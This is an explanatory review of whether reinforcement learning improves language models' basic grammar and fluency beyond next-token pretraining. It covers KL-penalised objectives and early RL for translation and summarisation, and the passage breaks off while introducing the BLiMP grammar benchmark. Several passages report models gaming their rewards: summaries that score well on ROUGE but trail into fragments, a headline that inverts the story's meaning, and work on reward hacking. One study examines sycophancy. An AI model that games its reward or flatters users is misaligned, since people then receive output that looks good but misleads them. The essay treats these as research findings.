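# Does reinforcement learning add anything to next-token prediction for basic language understanding and generation?

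## The question, and what each kind of training does

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of writing. This stage is called pretraining, and a model with only this training is called a base model. Nearly every model the public talks to has also gone through post-training, which usually includes reinforcement learning (RL) among other methods. In RL, the model generates its own outputs, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more probable.

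In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University, Lambert (2026) showed a SemiAnalysis estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined computing power. In that estimate, pretraining fell from 67% of the total in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and RL rose from 5% to 55%. This growth raises the question of whether RL adds anything to a model's basic ability to understand and produce language beyond what the model already learned from next-token prediction.

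For large models, reinforcement learning (RL) adds very little to grammar and word meaning, which next-token prediction teaches by itself. RL has a much larger effect on which outputs a model produces, mostly by shifting probability among things it could already write. This shift can be big enough to look like a new ability, and with the right kind of reward, RL can also bring out behaviour that the starting model almost never showed. Much of the disagreement in the literature comes from failing to distinguish these cases, or from crediting RL with the effects of other training that happened alongside it.

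### Next-token prediction

Write a text as a sequence of tokens $w_1, w_2, \ldots, w_n$. The model has adjustable parameters, written $\theta$. Given all the tokens before position $t$, written $w_{<t}$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})$ to the token that actually comes next. The training loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t}).$$

The actual next token adds about 0.36 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.70, and about 3.0 if the model gave it 0.05. Training changes $\theta$ in small steps to reduce the total loss. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at every position is the token that comes next.

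Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token prediction loss as pretraining, but developers replace general writing with a small set of chosen examples, typically a prompt followed by a good response. So the results of SFT are not evidence that rewards are necessary.

### Reinforcement learning

In RL there is a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ that the model itself has just written. The usual objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

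$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward, a single number for the response, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over responses drawn from the current model $\pi_\theta$. $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the model from before RL. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi_\theta$ has moved from $\pi_0$. It is the average, over responses from $\pi_\theta$, of the logarithm of the response's probability under $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $\pi_0$, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, so a large $\beta$ keeps the model near $\pi_0$ even when moving further would increase the reward.

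*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that the second term, the KL penalty, preserves the fluency and diversity that the model gained in pretraining. Without the penalty, if one response has the highest reward, the best policy is to produce that response every time. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because the objective puts no value on variety. In practice, this collapse makes the text less fluent and more repetitive.

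Two kinds of RL dominate. They share this objective and differ only in where $r$ comes from (*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, 2026). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers train a reward model to predict which one people prefer, and that model's output is the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the response, for instance by comparing its final answer with a known one.

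Real training recipes use these stages in sequence. Tülu 3, an openly documented model family, went through SFT on about a million examples, then training on about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on about ten thousand prompts, according to Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A language model can already write when RL begins, unlike the agent in classic RL, which starts out acting at random.

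### How the two methods are related

The formulas look quite different, but the updates they produce have the same shape. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same textbook, writes the general policy-gradient update, the rule behind most RL on language models, as a product:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely. $\Psi$ measures how good $y$ was, often relative to the model's average response. The update makes $y$ more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

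If every sample $y$ gets a reward of $\Psi = 1$ and comes from a fixed collection of human text instead of from the model, the policy gradient becomes the next-token update. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) states this for SFT, and the same algebra applies to pretraining.

The same gradient can also be written as an average over tokens that the model samples, as in RL. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the implied reward is then $1/\pi_\theta$ for the true token and zero for every other token. If the true token has probability 0.05, the model would sample it one time in twenty and receive a reward of 20, which averages out to 1, so the two forms agree. The second form shows that next-token training never penalises a wrong token directly, and that wrong tokens lose probability only because the probabilities must sum to one.

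The methods differ in who writes the text and how it is scored. RL can directly make the model less likely to say something it tends to say, which training on a fixed set of good examples does only indirectly. But RL can learn only from what the model happens to write, and it gets much less information from each response, because the reward is usually one number for the whole response, while next-token training has a target at every position.

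Some methods combine elements of reinforcement learning and next-token prediction. For example, Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), as described in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), has the model generate responses, discards those with zero reward, and trains the model on the rest with the same next-token loss used in pretraining.

### What the penalised objective aims at

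The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. Treat the probability of each response as a free quantity, require that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative to zero. For each response this gives

$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0,$$

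where $\lambda$ is the multiplier that enforces the sum. Rearranging and rescaling,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\pi_0(y \mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

with $Z$ the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The new probability is the old probability times a factor that grows with reward. The form is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory from the 2000s. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayesian updating, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

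For example, suppose a base model is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and has three possible continuations: another quiz question (probability 0.70), the answer "Paris" (0.25), or a scrambled sentence (0.05). The reward is 1 for "Paris" and 0 for the others, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The factor is then $\exp(2) \approx 7.39$ for "Paris" and $\exp(0) = 1$ for the others.

| Continuation | Old probability | Factor | Product | New probability |
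|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another question | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| "Paris" | 0.25 | 7.39 | 1.85 | 0.71 |
| Scrambled sentence | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The products sum to about 2.60, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The model answered a quarter of the time before and now answers most of the time, without having learned any geography. The quiz question is still fourteen times as likely as the scrambled sentence, because relative preferences from pretraining carry over between outputs that receive the same reward.

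In the same example, the objective is 0.25 before training and about 0.48 at the optimum. If the model always answered "Paris", the average reward would be 1, but the penalty would lower the objective to about 0.31. With $\beta = 2$, the probability of "Paris" at the optimum is only 0.35, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is above 0.999.

This also explains how a model's most common output can change abruptly even if nothing new has formed inside the model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, note that a rare response overtakes a common one once its reward advantage, divided by $\beta$, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio of their old probabilities. If the scrambled sentence had earned the reward instead, it would have overtaken the quiz question at any $\beta$ below about 0.38.

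All this describes the ideal endpoint. Actual RL algorithms approximate the objective, and a run may stop well short of its optimum.

### Zero stays at zero

A fourth continuation in the example could be an answer in a language absent from the training text, with probability zero. No reward, however large, could bring that answer into the optimum, because zero times any factor is zero. Removing the KL penalty would not help, because a response that the model never writes never receives a score.

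Taken literally, this rules out almost nothing, because the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities gives virtually every token string a tiny positive probability. Li and Liu therefore propose asking about "accessible support", the behaviours a model can practically produce with a finite amount of sampling and search. Some behaviours lie in what they call basins and appear in ordinary sampling. Others lie in tails and appear only over many tries, or lie behind barriers and require a series of individually unlikely steps.

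In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured how often several open Qwen models produced a particular line of film dialogue, then ran RL with a reward only for the complete line. One model showed no visible progress for about forty training steps, but its rate eventually rose from 3.5% to 99.9%. Another model's rate rose from 0.5% to only 10%. Models that never produced the line in 10,000 samples before training still never produced it afterward. When Clay and colleagues first used SFT to make the line more likely, RL succeeded at every model size.

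They also tried a denser reward, which gave partial credit based on how few edits separated an output from the target. With it, the model that started at 0.5% reached nearly 50%. Clay and colleagues conclude that the ceiling comes from all-or-nothing rewards rather than from RL itself. That seems right for this model, which started low but above zero. In a companion test on a single mathematics problem, partial credit took a model from about 4% to 92%, but a version that they had deliberately trained away from the answer stayed at 0% under either reward, even though it learned some of the intermediate steps. The experiments are good evidence about the mechanism, but they provide little evidence about grammar because they cover only one quotation and one mathematics problem.

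A model may be able to perform all the steps of a solution and still never combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) separates these two abilities, using synthetic tasks and three small models. Some checkpoints performed every step reliably but gained nothing from RL, because they never sampled a complete solution. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining steps was enough to make RL work. Qu concludes that we can't answer whether RL teaches new abilities or only amplifies existing ones without specifying what the base model can already do.

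### Which abilities count as basic

Language ability includes at least two kinds of skill, which *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) calls formal and functional competence. Formal competence is getting the form of language right. English speakers know that *blick* could be a word and *bnick* could not. They say "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep", making the verb agree with "dogs" rather than the nearer noun, "bedroom". They also accept "a beautiful five days in New York", even though "a days" is wrong. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, such as making a request, following a story or drawing a conclusion. It requires reasoning, world knowledge and social sense.

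Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words, and how those meanings combine in a sentence, as part of formal competence. They count general knowledge about the things words refer to as part of functional competence. A model can have the first without the second. In one of their examples, models handle the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but when told that the syntax is better, they may fail to infer that the semantics is better too.

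The distinction between formal and functional competence is based on evidence from the human brain. People with severe damage to the language areas can still play chess and do arithmetic. A language model need not separate the two in the same way, but the distinction is still useful for classifying tasks because the case for RL differs so much between them. Mahowald and colleagues find formal competence in many models trained on word prediction alone, while functional competence is patchy and often improves with further training, including RLHF. "Basic understanding and generation" here means mainly formal competence, plus the simplest functional uses, such as grasping what a short passage states. Someone who also counts reasoning about the passage as basic will give RL more credit, even if they accept the same experimental results.

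### Three senses of "adds"

RL might let a model do something it could not practically do before. It might make an existing ability easier to access, so that the model now does when asked what it used to do only occasionally. Or it might change the model's preference among outputs that were all within easy reach, such as a formal reply over a casual one. Li and Liu call the first "capability creation" and use "elicitation" for reweighting what was already accessible. In the formula, easier access and changed preference are the same operation. They differ in whether a standard of correctness exists outside the reward. Answering a question with "Paris" instead of another quiz question shows better access to an ability, while going from "Paris" to "Great question! The capital is Paris" is a change of preference.

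To tell a new ability from easier access, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that is right 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@32 of about 48%, and a pass@256 above 99%. In practice, as Wu and colleagues explain, researchers estimate pass@$k$ by drawing $m$ samples, counting the $c$ correct ones, and computing the chance that a random set of $k$ from the $m$ contains at least one correct sample.

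If RL raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged at large $k$, it has made existing successes more frequent, which the literature calls sharpening. If both rise, it is called expansion, which is better evidence that the model can do something new. Researchers have long disputed whether RLVR produces sharpening or expansion in mathematics. For language, guessing alone gives a pass@32 of practically 100% on a yes-or-no grammar question, so the measure is informative only on tasks where a guess is unlikely to be right.

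*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) located the internal network activity associated with two faults, repetitive text and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), and tracked it through controlled training runs. SFT substantially altered the small set of internal directions that supported each behaviour, whereas reward training mostly left those directions in place and changed how often, or how strongly, the model used them. This fits the reweighting formula well, though the study examined two faults and no language skills.

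### What counts as evidence about RL

The most common comparison in this literature is between a chat model and the base model it came from, which tests all of post-training at once. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting, compares base models from Meta with instruction-tuned versions that also went through RLHF, safety filtering and training on format. Meta had released no intermediate versions that would separate these steps, so the study attributes the effect to "post-training" rather than to RLHF. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training has the same limitation.

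The only way to test what RL adds is to compare it with SFT on matched data. Both runs have to start from the same model and use the same prompts, and the SFT examples must be about as good as the responses that earn high reward. Li and Liu call any comparison between SFT and RL ill-defined unless it states where the demonstrations came from. If SFT imitates hurried crowd workers and RL uses rewards from a careful judge, RL may win only because the judge had better judgment than the workers. The tightest control is the STaR setup, which filters the model's own responses with the same reward that RL uses, then trains the model on them with next-token prediction. If RL still does better, the advantage must come from something that filtering leaves out, such as making bad responses less likely.

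The name of a stage can mislead, because SFT passes on the effects of RL when its examples come from a model trained with RL. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, went through SFT on about 800,000 examples, and Lambert notes that its developers drew them from a version of the model that had already been through large-scale RL. The effects of fine-tuning can also be wrongly credited to word prediction. Mahowald and colleagues warn that claims about what "language models" can do often rest on fine-tuned systems, in which case the results are weak evidence about word prediction alone.

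## 2015 to 2019: rewards for translation and summaries before large models

Researchers tried RL on text years before chat models existed. They used small networks, each built for a single task such as translating German into English, and first trained them on source texts paired with human-written outputs. This first stage was also next-token prediction, with the source text as added context. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) gave two reasons to add rewards afterward.

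One problem was a mismatch between training and use, called exposure bias. In training, the model predicts each word from the words a human wrote before it, but in use it has to continue from its own words, which may be wrong. A single mistake can leave it continuing from text unlike anything it saw in training, which makes further mistakes more likely. RL avoids this mismatch because the model trains on its own output.

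The other reason was that next-token training scores one word at a time, while researchers judged whole outputs by comparing them with a human reference. BLEU, the standard score for translation, measures how many of the output's words and short phrases (up to four words) also appear in the reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE, the standard score for summaries, measures how much of the reference appears in the output. ROUGE-2, for example, is the share of the reference's two-word sequences that the output contains. Ordinary training can't optimize these scores directly, because counting matches gives no gradient, but RL can, since it needs only a number for each output.

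Both scores are crude enough that they can rank a wrong sentence above a correct one. Suppose the reference is "The committee rejected the plan on Monday". The output "On Monday the committee turned the plan down" contains three of the reference's six adjacent word pairs, for a ROUGE-2 of 50%. "The committee approved the plan on Monday" contains four, for 67%, although it means the opposite. BLEU gives the correct sentence 0, because it shares no three-word phrase with the reference, and gives the wrong one about 49 out of 100.

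### MIXER

Teaching a network to write by reward alone is very hard because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ possible ten-word sentences, and almost none of them are good enough to reward. Ranzato and colleagues therefore proposed Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce (MIXER), which starts with next-token training and gradually moves to RL.

1. Train the model with the next-token loss alone. On one of their datasets, this left the model about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 words at each step, compared with about 10,000 for an untrained network.
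2. Let the model write the last two or three words of each output itself, and keep the next-token loss for the earlier words. Compute the BLEU or ROUGE-2 score of the result, and use it to update the model with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient rule, with each score measured against an estimate of the average.
3. After several passes through the data, extend the model's part by another two or three words. Repeat until the model writes the whole output.

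Ranzato and colleagues compared MIXER with ordinary next-token training and with Data as Demonstrator (DAD), an existing method that sometimes feeds the model its own previous word but uses no reward. The scores below are ROUGE-2 for headlines and BLEU for the other two tasks.

| Task | Next-token training | DAD | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing headlines | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
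| Captioning images | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER did best on every task, but the comparison with DAD makes it harder to credit the gains to rewards. In translation, DAD achieved about four fifths of MIXER's gain just by training the model to continue from its own words. It did so despite the obvious flaw that its targets still come from the reference. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", DAD trains it to write "walk" again. DAD made headlines slightly worse, so the reward seems to have mattered there.

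But the reward was also the test score, and a higher score did not guarantee a faithful headline. In one story, Greece's prime minister warned of bankruptcy unless the country took radical measures, but MIXER generated a headline stating that "greece does not take radical measures".

### Higher scores and human judgments

Google tested RL on a much larger translation system, described in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). The model trained on 36 million English–French sentence pairs until it stopped improving, then had about three days of RL. The reward was a variant of BLEU suited to single sentences, and the objective kept a small next-token term for stability. BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for English–French but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 for English–German.

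Some of the French gain could also be achieved without training, by changing how the system searches for a translation. The system compares several candidate sentences, and Google's researchers adjusted the search to favour candidates of a suitable length that covered the whole source. On development data, RL added about 1.7 BLEU points with the unadjusted search, but only 0.8 when both models used their best search settings. RL had partly taught the model not to skip source text or pad the translation, and a better search could also prevent these errors.

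Google then asked people to rate translations of 500 sentences, produced by a combination of eight models, from 0 to 6. The translations averaged 4.46 before RL and 4.44 after it, and human translations averaged 4.82. The sample and the BLEU gain were both small, so this doesn't prove that RL had no benefit. Google's researchers doubted the benefit enough to leave RL out of their experiments on production data. Without RL, the new system still closed 58% to 87% of the gap between Google's older translator and human translators, depending on the language pair.

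In summarization, the automatic ROUGE score and the human ratings moved in opposite directions. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) first trained a model on news articles and their summaries with the next-token loss. They then trained it further in two ways, with RL alone and with RL plus the next-token loss, using a form of ROUGE as the reward. Five people rated each of 100 summaries from 1 to 10.

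| System | Automatic score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Google English–French, before RL | BLEU 40.35 | Quality 4.46 |
| Google English–French, after RL | BLEU 41.16 | Quality 4.44 |
| News summaries, next-token loss only | ROUGE-1 38.30 | Readability 6.76 |
| News summaries, then RL alone | ROUGE-1 41.16 | Readability 4.18 |
| News summaries, then both together | ROUGE-1 39.87 | Readability 7.04 |

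RL alone produced the highest ROUGE-1 score and by far the least readable text. One of its summaries, about a motor race, trailed off into fragments such as "The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It still scored 50.00, while the next-token model's summary of the same article scored 41.58. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, summaries ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

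Training with both losses improved readability slightly over next-token training alone and raised relevance ratings from 7.14 to 7.45. This is the best evidence from the period that rewards could improve writing as readers judge it. It also suggests that continued next-token training was needed to keep the text fluent while RL changed the content. The KL penalty later served this purpose, and from 2019 researchers began to replace ROUGE with rewards based on human preferences.

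Results elsewhere were mixed. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) found RL training unstable but used it to set a new record on a standard Chinese–English test. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, concluded that RL's gains were hard to repeat when it was added to stronger systems.

### The constant-reward control

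Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether the reward was responsible for the gains. They trained a German–English model by next-token prediction and then applied REINFORCE with a BLEU-based reward, which raised the model's BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every output a reward of 1, the score rose to 30.72.

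A constant reward contains no information about quality, and on average its updates cancel out, but most of the individual updates push in the same direction. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Nine times in ten, REINFORCE samples the first word and raises its raw score by an amount proportional to 0.1. One time in ten, it samples the second word and lowers the first word's score by an amount proportional to 0.9. These changes balance over many samples, but a translation model rarely trains on the same context more than a few times, so in most contexts the leading word gains.

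Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect, because probability concentrates on words that were already likely. In their translation model, the average entropy of the next-word distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, fell from 3.45 to 2.82 after RL with the real reward. Earlier work on text generation had obtained similar improvements by sharpening a model's distribution without further training, which Choshen and colleagues took as a sign that peakiness might explain the BLEU gain. They also found that subtracting a baseline from the reward, which normally helps REINFORCE, stopped the model from learning.

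Their other main argument is that REINFORCE struggles to promote words that the model ranks low, because it must sample a word before it can promote it. A word with a probability of 0.001 has about a 2% chance of appearing in twenty samples, and in the meantime the leading words gain probability. In simulations with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, they gave the correct token a reward of 2, the ten initially most likely tokens a reward of 1, and everything else 0. REINFORCE moved the correct token into first place within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps.

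This matters because when the real model's first choice was wrong, the correct token was outside its top three about half the time. After RL, the correct token was more often first and less often second, with little consistent change elsewhere in the top ten. Choshen and colleagues concluded that RL was likely to help only where the pretrained model was already "nearly" correct. Their results look somewhat worse than they are because they counted only one reference word as correct at each position, while a real sentence usually has several good translations.

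They also proved that a popular alternative to REINFORCE, a form of minimum risk training, doesn't maximize the expected reward. The method compares only the outputs in the current sample, which biases the updates. In their counterexample, the best value of a parameter is 0.25, but training settles at about 0.295. The lost reward there is only about 0.002, so the proof is little evidence of how well the method works in practice.

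### Replies to the control

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the constant-reward test in two settings. In the first, both pretraining and RL used translated TED talks. The best method gained only about one BLEU point, and a constant reward gained 0.04. In the second, they pretrained on a different dataset and used RL to adapt the model to TED talks. With the usual search settings, BLEU rose from 20.35 to 24.86 with the best REINFORCE variant and to 27.08 with minimum risk training. A constant reward gave no notable improvement, although it made the distribution even peakier than the real rewards did.

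This is strong evidence that rewards can matter, and that peakiness doesn't raise BLEU by itself. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that Choshen and colleagues saw no difference because their model had little left to learn from data it had already trained on. They also found that low-ranked words could rise if the model sampled more varied outputs and if poor outputs received negative rewards. But ordinary next-token training on the TED translations reached 29.38 BLEU, better than any RL method. RL was useful here mainly as a substitute for reference translations, which the model never saw directly.

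*Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues, 2022), from the group behind the original criticism, tested two remedies. The first reduced the output vocabulary from tens of thousands of tokens to 1,000, so that RL had fewer options to explore. RL's average gain across four language pairs grew from 0.3 to 1.2 BLEU points, but the small-vocabulary models started out worse than the full-vocabulary models and were still behind them after RL. The second kept the full vocabulary and started the output layer from word representations in which similar words were already close together. This improved RL results by 1.5 points on average, and human raters also saw an improvement.

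### Translation with large models

RL is now a common stage in training translation models, usually with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several translations of the same sentence, and each one's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reward signal vanishes when all candidates do equally well. A constant reward would therefore teach the model nothing under GRPO, though work in mathematics has revived this kind of control using random rewards instead.

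The gains look more substantial than they did in 2016. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) reports that RL brought a 7-billion-parameter model level with leading commercial systems of the time, and attributes the improvement to RL itself rather than to the reasoning the model wrote before translating. A likely explanation is that large pretrained models already produce good translations among their samples, the condition Choshen and colleagues identified. The old difficulty remains, however. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a system for 1,600 languages, reports that RL was hard to apply after SFT because the model's distribution had become so narrow that gradients vanished. GRPO had to be modified, and the gains carried over to new data only when the training instructions were varied.

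RL is also clearly useful when there are no reference translations. In round-trip training, for example, a model translates a sentence into another language and back, and is rewarded for recovering the original. *Mending the Holes* (2026) trains a model on text in only one language, with a reward designed to prevent the model from earning high scores for bad output (reward hacking).

Developers have generally moved to better rewards. Tencent's *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model that grades each translation for accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural fit. Its successor, *Hy-MT3* (2026), reports that such judges agree with human ratings much better than BLEU-type scores, which measure word overlap. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) found that word overlap systematically favours the worst translations of social media posts.

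The choice of reward still determines which score improves. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) describes a translation model whose RL rewards came from language-model judges and COMET, a neural network that predicts human ratings. It scored lower on BLEU than models trained only on reference translations. Ranzato and colleagues had found the same effect in 2015. Their headline-writing model scored 8.16 on BLEU after next-token training, 9.32 after RL with BLEU as the reward, and only 5.80 after RL with ROUGE.

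In these early experiments, RL also needed a model that could already write. Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE to converge when starting from a randomly initialized model, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer explain that an untrained network produces nothing that earns a reward. After next-token prediction had taught the model to write, RL mostly tuned its output to the chosen metric.

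## 2018 to 2022: what next-token prediction learned by itself

In 2018, OpenAI began a series of models called GPT. Unlike the early translation and summarization systems, they were first trained on ordinary writing, not for a particular task. GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 had no reward training, so they are a good test of how much language a model can learn from prediction. Models in late 2026 do much better on most of the tasks these models were tested on, but post-training makes it harder to tell what prediction contributed.

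### Why predicting the next word teaches language

Predicting different words in the sentence "The letters on the desk were for Anna, so Tom posted them to her in the capital of France, Paris" requires different kinds of knowledge. After "The letters on the desk", a model that had learned only which words often appear next to each other would favour "was", since "the desk was" is common. Predicting "were" requires grammar, because the verb agrees with "letters". Predicting "her" after "so Tom posted them to" requires working out who the letters were for, and the only clue is the name "Anna" several words earlier. After "the capital of France", grammar would allow any city, so predicting "Paris" requires knowing which city is the capital.

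Predicting these words correctly lowers the training loss, and the total reduction depends on how often each kind of choice comes up. Agreement matters in nearly every sentence, so training puts strong pressure on the model to learn it. Getting a construction right barely lowers the loss if it appears only once in a million sentences.

A model can also learn whole tasks through prediction. When a web page quotes a French sentence and then explains it in English, a model has to translate the sentence to predict the explanation well. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) found many such passages in the training text for GPT-2, which they introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They point out that supervised training on a task minimizes the same loss as ordinary prediction, but only over the part of the text that contains the answer. A model that predicted all text as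 well as possible would therefore also do the task as well as possible, though experiments are needed to tell how close real training comes to this.

### Reading, translating and summarizing

GPT-1 only partly shows what next-token prediction learned by itself, because its results also depended on fine-tuning. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pretrained the model on about 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it separately for each task on labelled examples. It scored 59.0% on RACE, a set of English exams for school pupils, where the previous best was 53.3%. On a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, it scored 86.5%, up from 77.6%. When the researchers varied how many pretrained layers they kept before fine-tuning, each extra layer improved the results, so pretraining had clearly taught the model something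 useful.

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 8 million web pages, with no fine-tuning. Radford and colleagues tested it by writing each prompt so that the answer would be a natural continuation. They measured reading comprehension with CoQA, in which a series of questions follows a passage. GPT-2 scored 55 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answers from 0 to 100, while people scored about 89. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four older systems, even though those three had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. But it often relied on shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage.

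GPT-2 summarized news articles poorly. Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" after each article and kept the first three sentences GPT-2 wrote. The average ROUGE score was 21.4, barely above the 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article and far below the 32.8 of the best specialized system. The summaries got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash. Without the "TL;DR:" cue, the score fell to 15.0, so GPT-2 had at least learned that a summary usually follows "TL;DR:".

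GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it both with no examples and with worked examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, which don't change the model's parameters. They didn't test summarizing, but on other tasks GPT-3 performed much closer to the level of specialized systems.

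| Task and measure | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, several examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA, F1) | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 5 | 25.2 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA, %) | 63.2 | 76.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 |

GPT-2's translation scores also used examples in the prompt, and Brown and colleagues doubted that 35.0 was the best French-to-English score at the time. Even so, the translation results are striking because neither model was trained specifically to translate. The GPT-2 researchers had tried to remove all foreign-language pages and left only about 10 megabytes of French. GPT-3's training text was 93% English, which probably explains why it translated into English much better than out of it. A single example in the prompt raised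 its French-to-English score from 21.2 to 33.7. One sentence pair is too little to learn French from, so the example must have mainly shown the model which of its existing abilities to use.

GPT-3 did no better than chance (49.4%) when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It had similar trouble judging whether one sentence implied another. The word-meaning result could be a gap in basic language, since word meaning is part of formal competence, but Brown and colleagues suggest that comparing two passages was hard for a model that reads only from left to right. GPT-3 handled new words well in a handful of informal trials. When told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, the model wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", with a plausible past tense.

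### Could readers tell its writing from a person's?

Brown and colleagues had models of several sizes write articles for 25 headlines and subtitles from a news site, with three real news articles in the prompt as a guide. About 80 Americans per model then judged whether each article came from a person or a machine. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Source of the machine-written articles | Readers' accuracy |
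|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 86% |
| Smallest GPT-3 model (125 million parameters) | 76% |
| GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters | 55% |
| Full GPT-3 | 52% |

People still had 52% accuracy in telling the full model's articles from human-written ones when the articles were about 500 words long instead of 200. Only 12% of judgments were right for the model's most convincing article, which was about a split in the United Methodist Church.

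This is strong evidence that prediction alone can produce about a page of fluent prose. It is much weaker evidence that the articles made sense or were true, because the readers had no way to check the facts. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) found that untrained readers couldn't identify GPT-3's writing in three domains, and that they judged mostly by surface qualities. Training the readers did not reliably make them more accurate.

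### Measuring grammar with minimal pairs

*BLiMP* (2019), the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, tests grammar more directly, without requiring the model to write anything. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, covering 12 areas of English grammar. The two sentences in each pair differ in one point that makes one of them ungrammatical. The model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%.

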